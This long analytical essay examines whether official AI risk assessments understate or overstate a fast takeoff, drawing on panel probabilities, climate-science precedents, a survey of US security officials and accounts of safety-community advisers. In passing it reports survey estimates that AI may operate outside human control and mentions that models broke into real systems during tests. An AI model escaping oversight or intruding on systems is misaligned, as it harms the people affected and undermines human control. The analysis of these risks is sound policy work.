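P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10 = 17.5%

Using the median discards the panel's best information if the two highest estimates come from people who have seen unpublished results. But if those two people are overconfident, using the mean would let their poor judgment raise the figure from about 7% to 17.5%. If the panel published all ten estimates, readers could see that the choice between median and mean matters.

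The unanimous sentence also isn't biased downwards in any simple sense. "Possible" fits the member at 70% as well as the one at 1%. Worried readers may take it as a warning and sceptical ones as a formality, so the panel has hidden its disagreement without lowering its estimate. If the members at 50% and 70% were the insiders, ordinary averaging would put both the median and the mean well below what insiders expect, even if nobody had been timid.

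### Scenarios without probabilities

Bengio and his co-writers describe four scenarios for 2030 and avoid averaging by not giving any of them a probability. People who disagree strongly can all accept such a list, but a government cannot easily use it to decide how much to spend.

Suppose the chance of a major AI disaster is 1% if progress slows, 2% if it continues and 10% if it accelerates. One official gives these paths probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, which makes the overall risk 2.4%. Another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, which makes it 5.9%. Both could accept the same list of plausible scenarios, and one could still propose a budget more than twice the size of the other's.

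A list of outcomes without probabilities also hides changes of mind. Authors who privately gave acceleration a 5% chance in one edition and 40% in the next could write "plausible" both times. Nobody can score the authors afterwards either, because a Brier score needs a probability. The list includes both a stall in AI progress before 2030 and an acceleration, so neither outcome would show that it was wrong.

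Reports drafted by consensus can still give numerical probabilities. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%, while "plausible" has no agreed range. Governments approve sentences containing the defined terms line by line.

Authors who disagree about how probable a scenario is may still agree on what would follow from it. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which forecasters answered many of the questions for specific scenarios of AI progress. This partly separates the risk that rapid progress adds from the risk that exists anyway. Readers can combine such answers with their own view of how fast AI will improve, as the two officials in the example did. An official report could publish conditional estimates even if its authors disagree about takeoff.

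### Evidence about things that have not happened

The Safety Report synthesises existing research, as most scientific assessments do. This practice favours claims about things researchers can already observe. They can collect cases of AI-assisted fraud or test whether an AI model finds security flaws, but for an intelligence explosion they have only trends, models and opinions, which count for less in academic work than observations.

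A writer may therefore be tempted to report that there is "no evidence" of an intelligence explosion, which is true in one sense but tells a reader very little. Nobody would have observed an explosion by 2026 whether one is going to happen in 2029 or never, so the absence of one so far should not change the probability of either outcome.

Missing precursors are another matter. Suppose that, if a fast takeoff were coming in 2029, there would be an 80% chance of seeing AI measurably speed up research by 2026, and that otherwise there would be a 40% chance. Someone who begins with a probability of 20% for the takeoff should move as follows:

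- If researchers find the speed-up, the odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability rises to 33%.
- If they look properly and do not find it, the odds fall to a third of what they were, and the probability drops to about 8%.

This is a reason to care about studies such as METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data, which found a speed-up but gave a wide range for its size. In the invented example, even a clear result leaves the probability of a fast takeoff below 50%. A panel that waits for observations to settle whether a fast takeoff will happen will therefore be waiting until one does.

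Both international reports call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The United Nations panel adds that the evidence might arrive too late for governments to make the decisions it was meant to inform. Still, the authors have not restricted themselves to observed evidence. The Safety Report's team cited the pilot study with only eight AI experts, presumably because nothing better existed on the probability of faster progress.

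Reports still need some filter, because people can imagine far more catastrophes than a report has room for, and most will never happen. Asking for published work makes advocates of each scenario write down their assumptions, as in the economic models of an intelligence explosion, so that others can challenge those assumptions. The filter becomes a problem when authors treat a well-argued model as no better than a guess because neither involves an observation.

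### The climate precedent

Climate science offers the best-documented case of scientific panels being too cautious. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared projections with later observations and argued that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed this mainly to professional norms of restraint, scepticism and moderation, which lead scientists to demand more support for a dramatic result than for a dull one. Because this explanation does not depend on governments editing the text, it could apply just as well to an AI report whose authors have complete freedom.

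Sea level is their clearest example. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) found that the sea rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's 2001 report had given a best estimate of less than 2 millimetres a year.

The next IPCC report, in 2007, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. That range left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, above all in West Antarctica, because the authors did not think they understood the process well enough to quantify it. They mentioned separately that one simple assumption about ice flow would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper end, bringing it to as much as 79 centimetres. In 2013, with better models of land ice, the IPCC raised its range to between 26 and 82 centimetres. The periods and emissions scenarios differ somewhat,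 but the new upper end was close to the 79 centimetres that readers could have calculated in 2007 if they had looked beyond the headline range.

Brysse and colleagues also examined predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic. In February 1992 NASA scientists announced that conditions were favourable for severe Arctic ozone loss. The stratosphere then warmed, and no ozone hole formed there that winter. Critics accused the scientists of scaremongering over the apparent false alarm, which gave anyone who saw this a reason to be more cautious about issuing later warnings.

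Climate panels have also overstated risks. The most famous example is in the Asia chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report, which gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The authors took the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, questioned the passage before publication. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

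The date appeared deep in a chapter, not in the summary that governments had approved line by line. That weakens the idea that scientists, left alone, always choose the less dramatic claim. It also suggests that government review can help catch exaggeration if authors listen to the reviewers.

Temperature is further counter-evidence. The IPCC's 2013 report noted that 111 of 114 model runs had produced more warming between 1998 and 2012 than actually occurred. The models did well over longer periods. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 were consistent with later temperatures, or 14 after correcting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

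Climate scientists were not too cautious about everything. Brysse and colleagues chose their main cases to illustrate a tendency to underpredict, and they acknowledged that panels had sometimes overpredicted. Projections of average temperature, which rest on well-understood physics, were mostly sound. The clearest underestimate occurred because report authors left out of the main figure a process they knew about but could not model.

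### How far the comparison holds

Automated research resembles the ice sheets because the people who write official AI reports know that AI may speed up its own development, but not by how much. The Safety Report's projection that AI will handle tasks lasting several days by 2030 assumes a constant doubling time, so it leaves out any future acceleration. A reader who takes that projection as the central estimate and overlooks the separate passage on automated research could repeat the mistake of those who quoted the 59 centimetres.

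The comparison is weak in other ways. Researchers know the sea-level projections were too low because they have measured the sea for decades. No comparable record exists for takeoff, so the climate cases show that a panel can err on the low side, but not that AI panels have done so. Physics also sets some limits on the argument about ice, while nothing as solid constrains the argument about how quickly research ideas become harder to find. A process omitted from an assessment could also turn out to have only a small effect.

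The social pressures also differ. Fossil fuel companies had strong reasons to call climate scientists alarmists, but AI companies make some of the boldest predictions about AI. An author afraid of looking foolish might therefore fear repeating a company's marketing as much as missing a danger.

The time available to correct a report matters most. The IPCC took six years to revise its sea-level range, while the sea rose by about two centimetres, but a fast takeoff might leave no time for a corrected edition. The climate precedent is therefore a good reason to check how official AI reports treat processes that nobody can quantify, but not a reason to multiply their estimates by a correction factor.

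### What officials say in confidence

To detect institutional caution about AI, researchers need to know what people in institutions think when no institution has to approve their answers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing this, with a confidential survey of people in and around the US security establishment. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey because its leaders worried that the national debate was "breathless in industry, ponderous in government".

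The institute invited 350 people to take the survey, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. The table shows the results most relevant to AI's future.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| When will AI match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expect it by 2035 |
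| How long from then until AI significantly surpasses people in all domains? | Median gap of five years; 20 respondents said it would never happen |
| Will reliable warning signs precede human-level AI? | 39% confident and 5% very confident; 39% sceptical |
| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers runs from 15% to 75% |
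| How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% |

The second question comes close to measuring expected takeoff speed directly, which few surveys do. The median gap of five years is slow by the standards of people who talk about takeoff in months, though a median does not show how many respondents expected something much faster. The typical respondent therefore expected human-level AI fairly soon and a gradual takeoff afterwards. If these views are common among officials, the near-absence of fast takeoff from government documents may reflect what officials believe rather than the suppression of their opinions.

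Respondents were much more worried about loss of control, which is a separate question from takeoff speed, than the calm language of the US threat assessment would suggest. But they may have understood the question in different ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the event as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". A respondent who was thinking of a temporary escape would give a higher probability, which might explain part of the very wide spread in answers.

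The press release also gets the main result wrong. It reports that 33% of respondents expected loss of control within ten years, whereas the survey found a median probability of 33%. If every respondent gave the event a 33% chance, the median would be 33%, but none of them would expect it to happen.

In written comments on what their community misunderstands, respondents most often criticised its slowness. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe "near-universal agreement" among them that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another thought that colleagues assume they have time to act, react and plan, when in fact they do all three slowly. Several said that the government lacks the technical staff to judge AI for itself and so depends on what companies tell it.

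This is the most direct testimony available that American institutions lag behind the people in them, but the respondents were describing other people. Those who agree to spend up to 50 minutes on a survey about AI probably follow the subject more closely than their colleagues do. They may be right that their colleagues are behind, or they may just be more excited about AI. Answering was also optional, and the comments were mixed. Some respondents thought the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. One complained that leaders had focused too much on risk, and a few rejected the idea of general intelligence or superintelligence as a guide to policy.

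The answers about regulation are weak evidence that people hold back in public. Of the 42 respondents who took the cybersecurity part, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that strong support for mandatory regulation in anonymous answers had not led to broad public calls for it. But this could happen without anyone toning down a forecast, since serving officials often cannot campaign for new laws and people may favour a rule without caring enough to demand it.

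The sample limits all of these results. The institute recruited through its professional networks and then through respondents' suggestions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people who consider AI important may be overrepresented. More than two-thirds of those invited did not take part. If 80% of all 111 participants expected human-level AI by 2035, the share among everyone invited could range from about 25%, if no non-participants expected it, to about 94%, if they all did. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which hosts a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The funder's views may have affected who was willing to take part.

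The survey is also a poor test of the US threat assessment. Only about 20 respondents, 21% of those with government experience, had served in the intelligence agencies, and the published results don't show whether any of them worked on the assessment. The assessment also mainly covers the year ahead, while the survey covers decades.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents' dates were close to those of professional forecasters. But one of the two forecasts they cite is for the first "weakly general" AI, a lower standard than human-level ability in every domain, so the dates may be close partly because the definitions differ. The survey closed days before OpenAI and others began to disclose that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure those events would have influenced the answers, and a second round with the same people could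 show by how much.

### A panel without governments

If government involvement were the reason official reports leave out fast takeoff, a comparable report written without governments should discuss it more. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) allows a rough comparison. Every five years since 2016, it has asked a panel of experts to assess the state of AI. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the third panel, which had twelve members and was led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published its report on 10 November 2026.

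The panel was willing to report bad news. It wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that investment in data centres had surpassed earlier booms. It also covered subjects that governments might prefer to avoid, including military AI and how little say the public has had in AI's development. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions, but none of them mentions AI doing AI research or an intelligence explosion. The first conclusion is that building ever larger systems with ever more data, the method behind recent advances, is running into shortages of data and computing power. The panel expected progress to shift towards better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

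In its last conclusion, which comes closest to addressing takeoff, the panel writes that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, that few people predicted it, and that if it continues "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much". This forecast assumes a constant pace. By the time the panel published it, more than three months after the employees' letter, several company leaders had already said that AI was speeding up its own development.

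Nominees from more than 30 countries read drafts of Bengio's Safety Report, yet it included automated research in its executive summary and made dramatic acceleration one of four scenarios. On this evidence, working without governments did not lead the AI100 panel to emphasize takeoff more. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the reports also differ in purpose. AI100 answers a fixed set of twelve questions about AI in general, while the Safety Report concentrates on emerging risks. AI100's twelve experts still had to agree on a text. The scientific norms that Brysse and colleagues describe could have affected both panels, or Wooldridge's panel may have found the case for a fast takeoff unconvincing.

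The panel expected its findings to be outdated before they reached readers, and Constantin notes that this warning appears in the last of its twelve conclusions. Such a general warning is easy to give. Readers learn to expect change, but not which of the other eleven conclusions to doubt.

### Why caution might be worth its cost

Report writers can answer that people listen to them only because they are cautious. An international assessment is useful because governments that distrust each other can accept it as a common starting point. If it predicted an intelligence explosion that did not happen, sceptical governments would have a reason to ignore the next edition, including its better-supported warnings about cyberattacks or biological weapons. The IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers took up one paragraph of a 938-page volume, and opponents of climate policy used it for years to attack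 the rest.

An accurate warning can look like a false alarm. If a panel correctly gives a disaster a 10% chance each year, the probability that nothing happens for five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the panel is more likely than not to look wrong over that period. A warning published without a probability would lose much of its credibility. Publishing the 10% figure would reduce the loss, because five quiet years are the most likely outcome at that probability.

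Caution can mean not claiming more than the evidence supports, as it does for scientists, but it can also mean preparing for unlikely events, as when an engineer designs a bridge for loads that will probably never occur. A panel that omits a possible fast takeoff because the evidence is thin is cautious in the first sense and incautious in the second. Its readers in government mostly need to prepare for unlikely events, as the engineer does.

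The defence therefore supports labelling uncertain claims more than it supports leaving them out. The IPCC eventually did this for ice. Its 2021 summary gives a likely range for sea-level rise, then adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. Governments approved the summary line by line, including that sentence. An AI panel could treat takeoff the same way, with a central projection, a separate estimate for the case in which AI speeds up its own development, and the full spread of its members' probabilities. The UN panel's mandate to document disagreements already allows it to publish that spread.

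## Whether advisers from the safety community tilt official reports

Cautious drafting could make official reports understate a fast takeoff, but the choice of authors and advisers could make them overstate it. Critics who make this accusation say that governments took their advice on AI from people who already feared a catastrophe. For the accusation to be true of takeoff, three things must have happened:

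- Governments selected advisers from the safety community.
- Those advisers expected a faster takeoff than the people governments would otherwise have asked.
- The published text changed as a result.

Each part of the accusation needs its own evidence. Suppose a reader is 90% sure about the selection, 60% sure that the selected advisers held faster-takeoff views, and 50% sure that such advisers would change a text. The probability that the whole accusation is true is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. Most of the published evidence is about selection.

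### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, is the best-known account. It reports that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and came to see an AI catastrophe as one of the main dangers to prevent.

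Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The table shows the main grants that Politico reported and how the recipients replied.

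| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million in 2022, for the first fellows | The fellowship pursues no particular policy and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks |
| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023 for AI risks; $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity | Strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its findings |
| CSET, the Georgetown research group | $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 | It has complete discretion over its research and recommendations |

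Good Ventures, another nonprofit that Moskovitz and Tuna run, gave Horizon a further $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Horizon's statement about screening is only partly reassuring. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document under which the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Under the same document, ideological diversity was welcome and no particular worldview was required. Horizon has since placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, as the Washington Examiner also reported.

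Congressional fellows help draft bills and brief politicians, but they do not write official assessments. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She and the other critics Politico quoted were not objecting to expectations of a fast takeoff. Politico's reporting shows that a funder worried about catastrophe paid for many people in and around government, but not how fast those people expected AI to improve.

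Other donors had done much the same. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. The practice gives wealthy donors more influence, whatever they believe about AI.

In a later case, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described this from released government records. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the arrangement differed from Horizon's. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior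 White House staff". He is best known for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy that people can support without expecting a fast takeoff.

The Examiner added that donors often support people who already agree with them, a caveat that applies to all these grants. A grant is therefore weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, though it can still help one set of opinions reach officials.

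### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The best evidence that advisers changed a government text comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Matheny was running RAND by then. In September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had given a Senate subcommittee six policy recommendations. Senator Ted Cruz later pointed out in a letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the order contained all six. He also cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which covers safety. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

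RAND therefore accepts that it advised the White House and disputes only how much. The six matching recommendations don't show who persuaded whom. Alstott had worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny, so officials may have turned to RAND because they already favoured its approach. Cruz was not neutral either, since his main complaint was that the order would help the government censor speech.

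Even if RAND wrote every word of section 4, that would reveal little about views on takeoff, because the executive order gives instructions rather than an assessment. Under section 4, the federal standards agency NIST had to develop safety standards, and companies had to report on how they trained and tested powerful models. Both measures could be sensible whether a takeoff lasts months or decades, or never happens. According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order also dealt with privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs, so safety advisers had not pushed out the subjects that Raji was worried about.

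RAND's publications are a better test of whether the money affected its conclusions about takeoff. Almost two-thirds of the $15.5 million from 2023 was for biosecurity. RAND received these grants before publishing its 2024 catastrophic risk assessment, which still left out superintelligence. It took superintelligence seriously only in its 2026 strategy paper, by which time AI companies were reporting that AI did much of their research. This timing is more consistent with RAND responding to AI progress than to the grants.

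RAND's staff also disagreed among themselves. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor the opposing movement for faster AI development was "particularly helpful" to policy. He also said RAND's mix of disciplines would frustrate anyone who tried to push an ideological agenda.

### Paul Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. They feared his association with effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom alleged the hiring had been rushed. It quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological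 and nuclear risks that the executive order required. But Kaushik also understood why the scientists were uneasy about a measurement agency having to evaluate hypothetical risks.

The appointment went ahead in April. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo called Christiano and four other new appointees "the best in their fields". Axios (2024) reported that Christiano became head of AI safety, where he would design and run tests of the most advanced models. He had run a team at OpenAI.

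Christiano's appointment is a clear case of a government selecting someone from the safety community for a senior post. The Daily Beast wrote that he considered the odds of AI eradicating humanity a coin flip. But he is also one of the best-known advocates of the view that takeoff will be slow, so fear of catastrophe doesn't necessarily go with expecting a fast takeoff. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that a slow takeoff, which he defined in terms of doublings of world output, was significantly more likely than a fast one.

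Whether Christiano's appointment brought faster-takeoff views into the institute depends on who would have got the job otherwise. He would have made the institute more moderate if the alternative was a theorist who expected AI to improve itself within days, but pushed it toward faster-takeoff views if the alternative was a measurement scientist who expected no takeoff at all.

His role also limited his influence on the text of a report. The head of a testing programme can decide to test whether models can do AI research, and this choice may reflect his fears, but he does not decide whether the models pass. His choice of tests could still increase the space that a report gives to automated research without changing any forecast.

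### The claims about Britain

Politico's article also said, in its one sentence on the United Kingdom, that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. After Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, an opinion piece in spiked (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed Silicon Valley billionaires, including Moskovitz, for making fringe ideas respectable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues more carefully that existential risk became a central concern in 2023 and often drew attention away from the harm that companies' control of AI was already causing.

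These claims are about people and political attention. If the safety community controlled the British government's AI work and expected a fast takeoff, that should be visible in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the report barely mentions automated research. The institute's staff may have feared a fast takeoff and kept quiet about it, but in that case the safety community's presence didn't change the text in the way critics suggest.

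The institute can also exert influence through Bengio's Safety Report because it supplies nine of the secretariat's fourteen members, though they do not control the text.

### Who writes the international reports

Bengio is from the safety community and is well known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI. Governments have made him chair of one of the two main international assessments, the Safety Report, and co-chair of the other, the United Nations panel. Some experts serve on both.

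The writing team is more mixed. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers besides the chair. Four work for Forethought, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which focus on the risks of advanced AI. Another four come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI and the KIRA Center (one from each), whose work overlaps with the safety community's. Together, these eight make up about a quarter of the team. An employer is only a rough guide to a person's opinions, and some of the university researchers also specialise in AI safety.

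Tom Davidson, one of the two Forethought writers, had already studied takeoff in detail and devised the 20%-to-100% measure of its speed for Open Philanthropy. The Safety Report does not state who drafted its passage on automated research.

Prominent sceptics also contributed. Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. They have argued that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI's economic benefits to be modest, is also a senior adviser.

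This mixture shows that the organisers didn't choose only believers, but not that the team was balanced. Two of the three sceptics were advisers rather than writers, so they had less power over the wording than Davidson did. Being listed as a contributor doesn't imply agreement, since Bengio and colleagues state that the text may not represent the views of any individual contributor. Kapoor came back after contributing to the first edition, which is mild evidence that he did not think the process was rigged.

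A rough formula shows how much the composition of the team could have moved a probability if the writers had averaged their opinions:

tilt = s × d

Here s is the extra share of safety-minded writers compared with a neutral team, and d is how much higher their probability of fast progress is than everyone else's. Suppose a neutral team would have had 10% from the safety community instead of 24%, so s is 0.14. In the pilot study that the Safety Report cites, AI forecasting experts' forecasts were 12 percentage points higher than superforecasters'. That difference would raise the team's average by less than two points. A difference of 45 points, as between the insiders and academics in the invented example of a fast takeoff, would raise it by about six. The 10% is a guess, and nobody knows the real difference between the writers.

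A report's choice of subjects is not an average of its writers' views. A single writer who knows the research on takeoff can propose a passage on it, and colleagues who think a fast takeoff unlikely may accept the passage if it is hedged enough. The report would then give takeoff more attention without assigning it a higher probability. The contrast with Stanford's AI100 panel, whose main conclusions left out automated research, is weak evidence that the choice of writers affects whether a report discusses takeoff.

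The Safety Report's passage on automated research gives little sign that believers in a fast takeoff controlled it, since it includes several points they could easily have left out. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They report that AI agents outperform people on research engineering tasks lasting two hours but do less well on tasks lasting eight. They add that such tests leave out obstacles such as unclear goals and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm works, and that slow feedback from large experiments could limit any acceleration. They also warn policymakers against both overreacting to AI and underestimating it.

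The overlap between the two international bodies matters more when someone cites them together. Suppose two independent panels are each three times as likely to issue a warning when it is justified as when it is not. If both issue one, a reader who started out 50% confident that the warning was justified should move to 90%. If one panel merely repeats the other, the reader should move only to 75%. The real panels fall between these cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent panels.

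However, the two texts differ on timing, since only the Safety Report allows for dramatic acceleration by 2030. If Bengio had imposed his own expectations on both, they would probably have been more alike. His greater formal control over the Safety Report might explain the difference, but so might that report's narrower scope.

### The State Department's commissioned report

Gladstone AI's 2024 report for the State Department is the official assessment most open to the accusation that advisers from the safety community tilted it. It compared the danger from AI to that from nuclear weapons and recommended possible prison sentences for unauthorised AI development. The Daily Beast put the report's cost at $250,000 in an article about the influence of "new age ideologues" on American policy.

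The criticism focused on Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report. He had been active for years on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety community. He had also done some work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the most pessimistic commentators on AI. Harris said he was not an effective altruist, but he did not answer The Daily Beast's request to clarify his work with the institute. The Daily Beast also suggested that the report served as publicity for a new political committee, Americans for AI Safety, which wanted strict AI laws by the end of 2024.

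Gladstone's co-founder Mark Beall had addressed some of this before the report came out, telling VentureBeat that the firm had accepted no venture capital or philanthropic money. Beall, who had previously led AI policy at the Department of Defense, also said it was wrong to think that effective altruists were duping American officials, many of whom had worked on AI long before the movement arrived in Washington. If the funding claim is correct, Gladstone differs in this respect from Horizon, RAND and CSET, and the case against it rests on its authors' beliefs and associations.

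Those beliefs may have affected the recommendations, which are matters of judgement. It is harder to say how they affected the report's account of insiders' views. If many of the company employees Gladstone interviewed were frightened, an alarming report would have accurately reflected what they said, and it could be close to insiders' expectations even if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

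The interviews might also have attracted the most worried employees. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20% of a company's staff expect a fast takeoff, and that they are three times as likely as their colleagues to speak to a contractor writing about catastrophic risks. They would then make up 43% of the interviews, and an honest summary would report more than double the true proportion. Any assessment that relies on volunteers faces this problem, even if its authors are unbiased, and choosing authors from outside the safety community would only partly solve it.

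The State Department paid for the report, but that doesn't mean it adopted the conclusions. Critics who cite the report as evidence of what the American government believed about AI need to show that officials acted on it.

### American documents before and after January 2025

The change of administration in January 2025 offers a rough test of whether advisers determine what official reports say. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the new government was openly hostile to the safety community. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was still attacking Open Philanthropy's influence that November. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI poses "some unprecedented risks" and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. If safety-minded advisers caused the earlier concern about advanced AI, that concern should have faded when they left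 and stayed low until they returned.

| Date | Document or decision | Treatment of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Biden's executive order; creation of the AI Safety Institute | Safety standards and reporting for powerful models |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | More emphasis on innovation, with national security testing kept |
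| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | No discussion of AGI or superintelligence, according to a commentary |
| March 2026 | Annual Threat Assessment | AI far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025, but superintelligence absent |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security | Voluntary government review of the most advanced models |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six AI companies | Voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight |

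The events of 2025 fit the personnel explanation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) recalls that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. The action plan followed a month later, and Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised it for ignoring AGI and superintelligence, which *Viewpoint* predicted would make AI's decisions even harder to explain.

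In 2026, concern about AI risk returned to the White House without advisers from the safety community. By May, Trump's team was close to adopting many of Biden's AI policies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the administration's hands-off position was breaking down because the models were becoming more powerful. Neither Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nor chief of staff Susie Wiles came from the safety community, but Bessent was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles was receptive.

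The administration was meanwhile keeping such people out. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that Burns had lasted four days and that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility to his former employer (Khanna 2026). Fall resigned after three months, Axios reported. The president's science advisory council had one scientist among its thirteen members, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

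In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If those reports are right, superiors can shape an official text without replacing its authors, and in this case the order probably made the public record less alarming.

This comparison is better evidence about AI risk in general than about takeoff. Concern about cyberattacks and the testing of models made up most of what returned in 2026, and neither administration's main documents forecast how fast AI would improve. The September agreement has "Super Intelligence" in its name, but the administration uses that term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as a voluntary deal about how companies govern themselves. Basu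 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The documents also serve different purposes. An executive order, an action plan and an agreement with companies all state what a government wants, so they should change with the president. The Annual Threat Assessment is the fairest comparison because the intelligence agencies publish it every year for the same purpose. AI became more prominent in it under an administration that distrusted the safety community, which suggests that events can raise official concern without sympathetic advisers. But the assessment does not mention superintelligence, as one would expect if official reports only discuss a fast takeoff when such advisers are involved.

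### Who else could have advised

People accused of excessive influence often reply that governments had few others to ask. Both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network told Politico that it grew because Washington lacked staff who understood the technology. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

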